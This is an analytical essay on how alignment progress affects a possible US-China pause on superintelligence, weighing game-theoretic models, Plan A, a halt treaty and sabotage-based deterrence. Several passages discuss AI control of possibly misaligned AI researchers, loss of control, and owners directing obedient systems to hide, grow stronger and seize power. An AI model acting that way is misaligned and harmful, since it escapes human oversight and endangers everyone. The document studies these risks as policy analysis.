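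The rival stays paused only because of the strange feature of the model noted earlier, which gives a paused state an 18 per cent chance of winning. If a paused state had no chance, the rival would get −0.15 by pausing and −0.03 by racing, so it would race with its unsafe system. The risk of losing control would then be 9 per cent, three times the risk if the owner raced alone, and the owner would get only 0.04. An owner that expected its rival to respond in time might well keep to the pause, even after a breakthrough. Much would depend on how quickly the rival could detect a breach.

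### A leader and a laggard

A mutual pause is hardest to sustain when the two countries are evenly matched. A leader that would win 88 per cent of the time under the pause, and that alone has the breakthrough, can expect 0.88 from keeping the pause and 0.80 from breaking it, because breaking it gives up complete safety for a victory that was already likely. With the values used here, a leader with the breakthrough breaks the pause only if its chance of winning under the pause is below 77 per cent.

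The laggard expects 0.12 from the same pause, and a breakthrough of its own would raise its payoff from racing to 0.31, so it would break the pause. The leader's payoff would then fall from 0.88 to 0.57. In this example, safety for the laggard alone does make Subversion more likely, as guessed earlier.

But the leader goes on pausing, because it would get only 0.07 by racing with its unsafe system. This counts against the earlier suggestion that a breakthrough by the laggard may be the most dangerous case. It does not settle the matter, because the pausing leader keeps a 62 per cent chance of winning in the model, and a real leader whose laboratories had stopped work would have less reason to keep pausing.

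Stafford and colleagues think how recklessly a laggard behaves depends on how far behind it is. They compare it to a runner near the end of a race. A runner far behind gives up, and one level with the leader may hope to win honestly, but one slightly behind can win only by taking a short cut. In their model, a laggard in that last position is dangerous if it is capable enough to have a chance of winning and hostile enough to dread losing. A laggard a few months behind seems to fit that description better than one years behind.

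### Can safer technology raise the total risk?

With the figures above, a mutual pause carries no risk of losing control. If only one state has the breakthrough, that state races, wins 82 per cent of the time and loses control in 3 per cent of those wins, so the total risk is about 2.5 per cent. If both states have the breakthrough and both race, the risk is 3 per cent. The breakthrough makes racing five times safer but still raises the total risk, because without it neither state would have raced.

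People tend to take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation, which built the web app with Robert Trager, gives the examples of seat belts and bicycle helmets, where risk compensation reduces the safety benefit but usually doesn't eliminate it. Competition reduces the benefit further. If competing companies all receive the same safety method, they may use it to build more powerful systems, which after a few years may be as dangerous as the systems they had before.

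The effect of better safety depends on how the companies were behaving at the start. If they were already building the most powerful systems they could, they can't trade extra safety for more performance, so every improvement in safety reduces the risk. If they were holding back out of caution, small improvements may encourage recklessness, and only the largest are certain to help. States that keep a pause are in the second group, because they are holding back as far as they can.

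Modeling Cooperation thinks it highly unlikely in practice that a safety improvement would raise the total risk, since that would require restrictive assumptions about how the competition works. The increase from zero to 2.5 per cent seems to contradict this because it has a different starting point. Modeling Cooperation considers companies that are already competing and adjust how much risk they take. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states choose between pausing, which carries no risk, and taking a fixed risk, so any state that stops pausing raises the total. How much to worry about risk compensation therefore depends on whether states would otherwise pause.

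In some of the app's cases, safety research also helps. Methods that do not carry over to more powerful systems reduce the risk, since they give developers no reason to build such systems. Many control measures may be of this kind. Improving only the leader's safety can also help. But according to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI (2023)*, subsidies for the more safety-conscious developer do not reliably make a race safer unless that developer is much more safety-conscious than its competitors.

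Stafford and colleagues find cases where safer technology raises the total risk. Their preliminary draft models two states that learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait. If there is a disaster, both states get −1. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets a payoff between −1 and 0. They call the size of the loser's loss enmity. The model therefore excludes governments that think losing would be at least as bad as a shared disaster.

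In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version of the technology carries a disaster risk above about 20 per cent, the leader and the laggard can both refrain from deploying it. Between 17 and 20 per cent, only the laggard can. Below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore end both states' restraint while leaving most of the danger. Larger improvements eventually bring the total risk down again, and it is lowest when the technology is either very safe or so dangerous that neither state will deploy it.

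Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research is more likely to reduce the total risk when enmity is high, because bitter rivals are already deploying their most dangerous technology and making it safer can only help. That reason would not apply if the United States and China had agreed a pause, so an advance in alignment that might help during a race could then do harm.

### What each state knows about the other

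*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the founding model of this literature. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by neglecting safety. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, information can also increase the danger.

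Emery-Xu and colleagues later generalised this model. In their version, if the better performer always wins and both sides know the gap between them, the leader's safety level equals the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9 and the gap is 0.45, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster when it deploys the technology is one half. If the gap shrinks to 0.09, the chance falls to one in ten.

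Whether openness about capabilities is dangerous depends on luck. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public knowledge of capabilities becomes more dangerous than secrecy once decisiveness, their measure of how much a small lead matters, exceeds 6. Their formula for who wins has the same form as Roussel and colleagues' formula, with decisiveness in place of 1/σ. A σ of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a decisiveness of 10, where openness is more dangerous than secrecy, and a σ of 0.2 corresponds to 5, where it is safer. The comparison is loose because the two models use different values for disaster, but it suggests that anyone recommending openness or secrecy needs a view on how much luck matters in AI research.

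The missile race of the 1950s shows the danger of secrecy. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that Moscow might have hundreds by 1959, and the United States built quickly because it thought it was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. They use the space race to show that openness can also intensify competition, since Washington sped up after the public launch of Sputnik showed that the two countries were close.

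### One decision, shared beliefs and no sabotage

All the calculations based on Roussel and colleagues' model share three simplifications, and each matters for a breakthrough.

The states choose only once, whereas a real government could keep the pause this year, watch its rival and reconsider next year. The fear of losing a valuable agreement might then discourage it from cheating. Repetition can also work against a pause. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game a state would pause until the gain from more safety research became smaller than the gain from getting ahead of its rival. A breakthrough could make that happen sooner by leaving less for the research to achieve.

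The states also agree about the danger. Suppose instead that the rival thinks the breakthrough is worthless but expects the owner to act on it. In the one-sided example, the rival would then expect −0.43 from pausing and −0.33 from racing, so it would race. Sabotage would be worth up to 0.83 multiplied by its chance of success, nearly twice as much as if it believed the owner. The rival may therefore be more dangerous when it doubts a breakthrough than when it accepts it. (This assumes that the owner is sincere, which the rival may doubt as well.)

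Finally, the model does not include sabotage as an option. The 0.44 above measures a temptation and does not account for the owner's defences, retaliation or decision to strike first.

Two studies from RAND, an American research organisation, relax some of these assumptions. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing between a baseline and an accelerated strategy, first in a single round and then over time. Both countries have the same information, and one of them is certain to build AGI. Countries accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. An alignment breakthrough lowers the perceived risks and so favours acceleration. Because the game has no option to stop, it is a better guide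 to a slowdown than to a pause.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage from its first game, in which the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which an AGI breakthrough might produce), repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play has this effect even though game theorists often expect repetition to support cooperation.

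Only Root's last extension points towards restraint. When he adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, cooperation to stop the spread of AGI becomes possible. He lists misalignment, misuse and proliferation among those risks. An alignment breakthrough would remove only misalignment, so some shared reason for restraint would remain even if neither government still feared losing control of its own system.

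## The case that alignment progress makes restraint easier

The argument so far treats an alignment breakthrough mainly as a threat to a pause. On the opposing view, governments that pause until superintelligence is safe need progress in alignment for the pause to end well. Without it, they must either pause forever or resume while the danger is as great as it was at the start. Progress also gives the leader something to share with the laggard, and it limits the damage if the pause breaks down.

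### Why a long pause is hard to hold

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a halt that could last for decades. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Under its plan, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than some well-known models of 2025 needed. Training with more than a hundredth of that amount would require approval. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

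Limits on computing power weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, one chip could do what 27 do now, and 16 unmonitored chips might no longer be harmless. They would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Even so, one discovery could undo years of effort to restrain AI development. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress.

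Agreements also weaken over time for political reasons. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's *AI 2040* (2026) presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of its text, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades before the last of them expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

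If a pause has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing in any given year, it has a 21 per cent chance of lasting 30 years and a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten. On these rough figures, alignment progress that cut the time needed from 30 years to ten would nearly triple the chance that the pause lasted long enough.

The previous sections suggest that progress might also make a collapse more likely in each year. But the yearly risk would have to rise from 5 per cent, which is a guess, to more than 14 per cent before it outweighed the benefit of a shorter wait. A large enough breakthrough could well raise it that far, though slow, widely shared progress probably would not.

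### If the pause would fail anyway

In the worked examples, a breakthrough that ended a pause raised the total risk of losing control from zero to about 3 per cent, assuming the pause would otherwise have held. If the pause might have failed anyway, the breakthrough looks better, because without it the states would have raced with a 15 per cent risk.

With those figures, a breakthrough that was certain to end the pause would still lower the total risk if the pause already had more than a one-in-five chance of failing. Given how long arms treaties tend to last, that condition is easy to meet. A smaller advance that cut the risk of racing only from 15 to 10 per cent would lower the total risk only if the pause already had more than a two-in-three chance of failing.

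Better safety methods would also help if a government cheated by running a secret project. It could hardly ask foreign experts to check its work, but it could use whatever they had published.

This is probably the best argument for pursuing alignment during a pause, but it leaves out the risks of war and domination.

### Who decides that superintelligence is safe

The Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence that would be lifted only with strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Tens of thousands of people had signed the statement by the time Scher and colleagues wrote. But it is a public appeal, with no provision for who would judge whether either condition holds. Chinese and American scientists might disagree, or might have different evidence if the most important results were secret. It is also unclear which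 countries' publics would have to approve.

The condition that a pause can end only with public support could help keep the pause in place after a breakthrough. Scientists might accept that superintelligence had become safe while most people still did not want it, because they feared for their jobs or did not trust whoever would own it. A government that took the condition seriously would then have to continue the pause.

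Scher and colleagues suggest stricter terms. Alignment researchers should have a multi-year record of solving the problems in their field, and there should be an established consensus about which methods would work on superintelligence. Governments should have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. A cautious project under global monitoring would then build superintelligence. Leaders might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the halt, and Scher and colleagues expect this to take years even if somebody solved alignment quickly.

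No single laboratory's announcement could meet these terms, however impressive, because a record takes years to build. The owner of a breakthrough would have to show it to other researchers and wait, which would give its rival plenty of notice before the halt ended. The monitored project may matter even more, because if a joint project follows the halt, neither government needs to fear that the other will race once the halt ends.

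However, researchers would have to build their record on models below the training limit, and Katzke and Futerman question whether methods carry over to far more capable systems. Even a perfect record might not show that superintelligence would be safe, so honest experts could still disagree after ten years. Each government could then listen to the experts whose answer it preferred.

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A majority of two requires both, so either government could in practice veto ending the halt. If the United States thought superintelligence had become safe but waited for China to agree, China would have a reason to keep finding fault with the evidence, because a country that is behind loses little from delay and might lose a great deal when the halt ends.

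If Washington goes ahead with building superintelligence, it breaks the agreement. The first article of the draft treaty in the full version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) forbids every party to develop superintelligence by any means, with no exception for a government that sincerely believes it can do so safely. The other members could respond with diplomacy and sanctions, and then with measures to disrupt the project. The draft includes a process for settling disputes to avoid unnecessary action of this kind. That process would have to work fast, because Beijing could not easily tell an honest disagreement from a bid for dominance.

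Scher and colleagues also foresee that leaders who suspect a secret project may face a harder decision, weighing the chance that it succeeds against the danger of ending the halt and building superintelligence themselves. An alignment breakthrough would make building it look less dangerous, so leaders might end the halt over a suspicion they could previously have tolerated.

### Paying the laggard in knowledge

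An exit rule does not reward the laggard for waiting. Stafford and Trager propose a pact that is meant to do so. Only the laggard stops, while the leader continues towards what they call transformative AI, a discovery that permanently changes the strategic situation. In return, the leader gives the laggard older discoveries in ordinary AI.

In the model, each state decides every round whether to fund research. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery brings some immediate benefit and has a small chance of being transformative AI. The state that develops transformative AI first gains in every later round, and the other loses. Under the pact, the leader shares one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the pact ends permanently and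 they race.

The leader gains because it is certain to win. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without having to develop it, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. Whether these benefits are enough to sustain the pact depends on the size of the lead. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, where losing is four times as bad as winning is good, the pact holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard thinks its chances of winning are good enough to race. If it is three or more ahead, the leader expects to win anyway and stops sharing.

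Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. They find it when four things are true:

- discoveries come often
- ordinary discoveries bring moderate benefits
- any single discovery is unlikely to be the transformative one
- a great deal depends on who wins

The last of these helps because high stakes make the leader willing to give something up for certainty even when it is well ahead, though one might expect them to make any bargain harder. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing to a quarter of its former level, the pact did not work at any gap. A large enough gap prevents a race by itself or makes a pact possible if ordinary discoveries are worth little, but both states race whatever the gap if those discoveries are worth too much.

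Stafford and Trager find that, for some parameter values, the pact can hold even when one side cannot see everything the other does. In one version, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research. In another, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares on a fixed timetable. Sharing knowledge is sometimes a better reward than money, because a leader that pays its rival to stop research pulls further ahead every year until it no longer needs to pay. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal at the outset. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to resume the race.

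Stafford and Trager do not model work on safety, but their results suggest that an alignment breakthrough could weaken the pact. A leader shares discoveries with a distant laggard partly to stop it from causing accidents. If research became much safer, the leader would have less reason to share, and the pact would hold in fewer cases. The pact also requires the laggard to concede the race. A government that expects the winner to dominate it permanently would want much more in return than the leader's older discoveries.

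Their historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban transferring nuclear weapons to other countries. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between states with the bomb and states without it. Some of them could have built a bomb within a few years. The superpowers then added articles that promised help with civilian nuclear energy, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons today, but only nine have.

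The promise of civilian nuclear help was probably important in getting countries to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although historians disagree about how far Washington saw it as a bargain. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries which received such help were more likely to seek the bomb, though one of these studies also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. The treaty is a poor guide to a US-China pause because it was an agreement between states that had the weapon and states that did not, and it did little to stop the two superpowers from building more.

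### Sharing the alignment method itself

The owner of a breakthrough could share the alignment method with its rival and propose that both keep the pause. It might not want to, because in the worked example of a one-sided breakthrough, the owner does best by keeping the method to itself. It then races while the rival watches, and expects a payoff of 0.67 to the rival's 0.06. If it shares the method, each side expects 0.50 if the pause survives and 0.335 if both race.

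Before anyone has made the discovery, however, a state that is as likely as its rival to make it has an expected payoff of about 0.365 if neither will share, the average of the owner's payoff and the rival's. A rule that obliges both to share gives a better expected payoff as long as the pause has at least an 18 per cent chance of surviving afterwards. So the time to agree on a duty to disclose alignment results is early, while neither government knows which of them the duty will help.

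A state that thinks it is more than 72 per cent likely to make the breakthrough would refuse such a rule even if the pause were sure to survive. American laboratories are ahead in AI, and American officials may well believe their chances are that good. In that case, they would accept the rule only if they valued something the model leaves out, such as a lower risk of sabotage.

Sharing a safe method may also lead the laggard to conclude that racing is now safe. In the example, the rival stays paused only because its own method is unsafe. Once it has the safe method too, the two states are in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and only penalties could keep them both paused. Sharing therefore works much better as part of an agreement that already has inspectors and penalties than as a gesture of goodwill. Governments could also begin by sharing methods that work only on present systems,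 since these make racing less tempting.

Nielsen's worry that alignment research speeds up AI itself applies more strongly to shared research, because both countries would gain the extra capability. The two governments would have to separate useful safety work from capability research disguised as safety work. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, gives the example of new techniques for "scalable oversight", which help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Officials would have to judge whether such work was likely enough to improve safety to justify the added capability. Scher and colleagues would allow developers to use only approved methods in monitored training runs. That would stop anyone from openly using a shared method to build a more capable system during the halt, but everyone would still know the method if the halt collapsed.

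### Restraint without a pause

The United States and China could reassure each other without pausing AI development. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for RAND, Mazarr suggests that they formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would be open about its own intentions and gather as much intelligence as it could about the other's progress. Both would keep developing AI, so that neither fell far behind. The main effort would go into resilience, which includes protecting data centres and infrastructure from attack, preparing the public for disruption, and research on alignment and control.

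Under this proposal, a breakthrough would need no special treatment, because nobody would have to leave an agreement to use it. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. If so, no single step, including a better alignment method, would let one country dominate the other.

Mazarr accepts that this could change if a single, profound threshold appeared and forced one side to face the possibility of strategic defeat. An alignment breakthrough might be such a threshold if fear of losing control had been the last thing holding a government back. He also thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. Because both would keep building, they would have no agreed point at which to stop if alignment research fell behind.

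### A joint ceiling on capability

Under Plan A, the two governments would raise a shared limit on AI capability. In Alexander's account, they first allow steady progress under supervision. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use them to work on alignment until around 2040. Once everyone is very certain that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to decide ordinary policy. The systems can then take as long as they need before they build superintelligence.

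Restraint therefore ends through many separate decisions. This should make each disagreement less dangerous, because a government that thinks the limit is too low is disputing the next step, not whether to build superintelligence at all. Both governments must raise the limit together, so it presumably stays where it is when they disagree. The scenario's rule, which a METR employee quotes in *Total research transparency would be nice*, is that if one side dislikes what the other is doing, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". The rule doesn't cover what happens if they fail to agree.

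Disclosure would be far more extensive than in any arms treaty. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, this includes alignment techniques. If laboratories obeyed the rules, Washington and Beijing would learn of any breakthrough at the same time, so one side could have a breakthrough the other lacked only by cheating.

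Openness should speed up alignment research as well. Few qualified researchers can now work with the latest models, but under Plan A anyone could pay to run experiments on them. The METR employee says the risks are hard to study today. When METR prepared a report on whether AI companies could lose control of their systems, it had to justify each question in advance. Company lawyers and press officers checked the answers, and for months only a handful of METR staff could see and discuss all the information.

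But cheats can use published research too. The supplement estimates very roughly that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under full openness, 47 per cent if researchers worked inside secure sites and published only edited reports, and 14 per cent if they could not leave those sites or communicate with the outside. The supplement still favours full openness, arguing that badly designed regulation is a greater danger than secret projects.

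Verification relies mainly on tracking chips. Few companies can design advanced AI chips and few factories can make them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. Sales records and electricity use would help them find existing chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of these and move them to data centres that both could audit. A secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence, which would give alignment researchers about that long to finish their work.

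It is much easier to count chips than to find ideas. A researcher can memorise an alignment method, and a small team could develop one on computers that no inspector would ever notice. The duty to disclose a breakthrough may therefore be the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, and an American promise that nothing is being held back would do little to reassure Beijing. (Proving that a disclosed result is real is a further difficulty, which a later section covers.)

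### Joint research and its limits

Under Plan A, AI would do most of the alignment research. Billions of copies of the most capable systems would work inside guarded data centres, while other AI systems from rival companies and countries monitored them. Because these AI researchers might be misaligned, the plan depends at first on control, and it also depends on stopping at a level of capability where control still works.

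Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to rely on AI systems to solve alignment. Early systems may not be good enough to do it, and systems that are good enough may be too dangerous to use. The early ones may not be controllable either. They would stop development before such systems exist, which is safer in the short run but gives researchers much weaker tools for studying superintelligence.

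The AI Futures Project has some sympathy for a complete halt, which it calls Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says a halt is preferable when the deal looks stable and building more capable AI early on would not help. The case for Plan A is stronger if alignment research needs capable AI or if treaties soon collapse. This is a problem for the view that alignment progress makes restraint easier, because if progress requires more capable systems, governments can get it only by relaxing the restraint it is supposed to support.

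Plan A would make the AI systems available to everyone in the world and give other countries data centres and a share of the wealth in exchange for following the rules. The American share of the world's AI computing power would fall from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent in 2040, while China's would rise from 8 per cent to 20 per cent. Everyone else would have 45 per cent in 2040.

In terms of the earlier model, this lowers the winner's advantage, which can keep a pause stable even after both sides have a breakthrough. But Stafford and Trager's objection to cash payments applies here too, because a leader may stop sharing once it no longer needs the laggard's cooperation. Plan A addresses this by giving each country the means to disable the other's computing. Each country's data centres would be within the other's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.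 Each country's chips would run only while the other kept sending them encrypted permission. If one government cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centres.

### What happens if Plan A fails

Forethought, a research organisation, is broadly sympathetic to Plan A, but in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* it worries about the computing power that would accumulate while software did not improve. The total computing power of the world's chips would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about a hundredfold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and perhaps a day if it failed in 2040.

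A government would have almost no time to respond to cheating at that speed, so the threat to destroy data centres would have to be believable and quick to carry out. Forethought doubts that it would be believable. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, China could expect to lose its own in return. The United States might also have copied its latest models to safety by then, in which case China would have wrecked much of its own economy without gaining ground in the race.

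China would carry out the threat only if it thought that a fast intelligence explosion posed an unacceptable risk of losing control. Forethought concludes that the arrangement depends on both governments continuing to believe this through changes of president and swings in public opinion. An alignment breakthrough would weaken that belief. If the research that Plan A is meant to protect went well, each government would have less reason to punish cheating, possibly years before either was confident enough to end the deal properly. Forethought suggests that automated systems could carry out the threat without human approval, which would solve this problem but create a new danger.

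Forethought would prefer to start instead by banning new chips and factories and letting software improve slowly. A cheat would then have much less computing power to exploit, and governments could still build more later if they needed it. The drawbacks are that software is easier to steal than hardware, and that developers might have to rely on smaller models whose reasoning people cannot read.

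Forethought also objects that Plan A brings China almost level with the United States in computing power and algorithms. If the deal collapsed without the data centres being destroyed, China would have a much better chance of winning the race than it has now, and Forethought thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator. Forethought does not consider the objection decisive, because it expects the plan to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination. American officials may weigh these risks differently, so the sharing that encourages China to stay in the agreement could deter the United States from ever signing it.

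## The case that fear of domination drives instability, aligned or not

Forethought's worry about a Chinese victory would remain even if everybody agreed that superintelligence was safe, because the worry is about who would command it. Some strategists think this fear is enough to destabilise a race whatever happens in alignment research. In their view, a rival that keeps control of its superintelligence is as threatening as one that loses it, so an alignment breakthrough would change less than the previous sections suggest.

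*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes this case most directly. It argues that a state racing to build superintelligence endangers every other state if it loses control of the system, and also if it keeps control, because the other states' fate would then depend on what that state wanted. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project before it finishes.

### How mutual sabotage could keep the peace

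Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. One state starts an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year.
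2. A small lead could then become a very large one. The leader might gain weapons that overwhelm any conventional force, or it might even escape the threat of nuclear retaliation.
3. Rivals can see this coming, because the work needs huge data centres and few AI companies can keep secrets from a foreign intelligence service.
4. Rivals can also disrupt it, because large data centres are very hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a standard one.
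5. Each state therefore expects its rivals to disable any bid for dominance, and does not make one.

MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that MAIM threatens action before a rival has finished building superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff already exists but has to be maintained. They argue that both governments should know the order in which responses would escalate, from spying through covert and open sabotage to physical attack, so that neither mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. They also want both governments to build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The threat of sabotage would also give each side leverage to demand inspections. The standoff could eventually end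 with a slow recursion under joint supervision, in which the states accept very little risk and negotiate how to share the benefits.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would work, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work. But Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage could make an agreement enforceable. Each government might then keep to a pause both because it fears losing control of its AI and because it fears sabotage. An alignment breakthrough would weaken the first fear but leave the second, since a rival would still want to disable any project that it expected to be used to dominate it. So if MAIM works, a pause could survive a breakthrough that would otherwise have ended it.

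### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman also argue that fear of domination makes racing dangerous, but they start from the American case for a race, which assumes that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should refuse to race, because the winner would have to overcome the dangers of war, loss of control and the collapse of its own institutions.

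The danger of war comes first. China would regard an American project that could cancel its nuclear deterrent as a threat to its existence, and it might gamble that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

- China fails to grasp what superintelligence would mean. But then China is not racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
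- The United States hides the project. They think this unlikely for work that needs so much electricity, hardware and staff.
- China thinks it is likely enough to win. But then the race is very close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Good security does not solve the problem. If Chinese spies cannot get into the project, China cannot copy its results to keep up, so it has more reason to attack.

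A decisive advantage probably requires very fast progress, which also leaves little time to develop new methods of control. The winner is therefore most likely to lose control of its system under the same conditions that would make victory most valuable.

An alignment breakthrough that kept working through very fast progress could let a state hope for a sudden, decisive lead without much risk of losing control. The danger of war would remain and might well grow, because China could no longer count on the United States to be cautious. If both states had the breakthrough, however, a close race would be less dangerous than Katzke and Futerman fear. Neither side would need much extra time for safety work, and a state that still hoped to win would have less reason to attack.

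### Who benefits when the shared danger shrinks

A simple calculation shows how unevenly the benefits of a breakthrough may fall. Suppose that one state builds superintelligence, and count extinction as 100 units of harm. Leaving war aside, the builder suffers only if it loses control. Its rival suffers then too, but it also suffers if the builder keeps control and dominates it. If *q* is the chance that the builder loses control and *D* is how bad the rival thinks domination would be, the rival's expected harm is

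100*q* + *D*(1 − *q*).

The table uses the risks from the earlier worked examples, in which a breakthrough cuts *q* from 15 to 3 per cent. The values of *D* are invented.

| | Expected harm before | Expected harm after |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | 15 | 3 |
| Rival that thinks domination as bad as extinction (*D* = 100) | 100 | 100 |
| Rival that thinks domination very bad (*D* = 60) | 66 | 61 |
| Rival that thinks domination tolerable (*D* = 10) | 23.5 | 12.7 |

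A rival that thinks domination is as bad as extinction gains nothing from the breakthrough. Hendrycks and colleagues in effect describe such a rival. If *D* is 60, the rival gains slightly, but the builder is now more likely to go ahead. If the chance that it builds was 20 per cent before the breakthrough, the rival is worse off once that chance rises above about 22 per cent. If *D* is only 10, the chance would have to rise above 37 per cent. The claim that alignment makes no difference to the rival therefore depends on an extreme view of domination, but a breakthrough can also leave a rival with a much milder view worse off.

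The builder would also be more willing to defy threats of sabotage. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, compares the outcomes that Washington might face. He values a joint slowdown as the chance of solving alignment with the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future shared with China. He values an unsabotaged American race as the chance of solving alignment without the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future that America dominates.

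Suppose that an American government values a shared future at 70, a future that America dominates at 100, and either failed alignment or nuclear war at zero. It thinks the extra time from a slowdown would raise the chance of solving alignment from 40 to 80 per cent. The slowdown is then worth 56 (80 per cent of 70) and the race 40 (40 per cent of 100), so the government should slow down even if China is bluffing. If a breakthrough raises both chances to 97 per cent, the slowdown is worth 68 and the race 97, and the government should defy China unless it thinks the chance of nuclear war is above 30 per cent. Other numbers would give other thresholds, but extra time is always worth less once researchers have solved alignment.

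Delaney points out that Washington could give in to Chinese threats while claiming to slow down for its own safety reasons. That excuse would be hard to believe after American scientists had announced that they had solved alignment. China might lose sympathy abroad as well. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even a racing state's allies would fear loss of control, so a saboteur can claim to protect them too. Allies who believed in the breakthrough would have less reason to accept that claim. The fear of sabotage would therefore outlast an alignment breakthrough, but it would probably do less to restrain the country that achieved it.

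### Aligned to whom?

The case so far concerns a system that does whatever its builder's government wants. Some writers who expect researchers to solve alignment think the first very capable systems will be like this. An obedient system may be easier to build than one with good values, and it lets people correct their mistakes. The people in charge of an AI project also tend to prefer their own aims to everyone else's.

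These writers fear that AI systems could cause a catastrophe even if they obey their owners. If more and more governments and companies acquire obedient systems that can improve themselves, each owner has to worry that another will tell its system to hide, grow stronger and seize power. If whoever does this first is likely to win, sooner or later somebody may try it, and humanity could die out for reasons unrelated to misalignment.

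One objection is that if a surprise bid for power can succeed, the first owner of such a system could presumably have used it to stop anyone else from building one. If the first owner could not do that, it is unclear why a later one would succeed. Perhaps stopping the others would be feasible but bloody, so a cautious owner would put it off until it was too late. The danger also depends on how many owners there are. Two governments might restrain each other, as nine nuclear-armed states have done so far.

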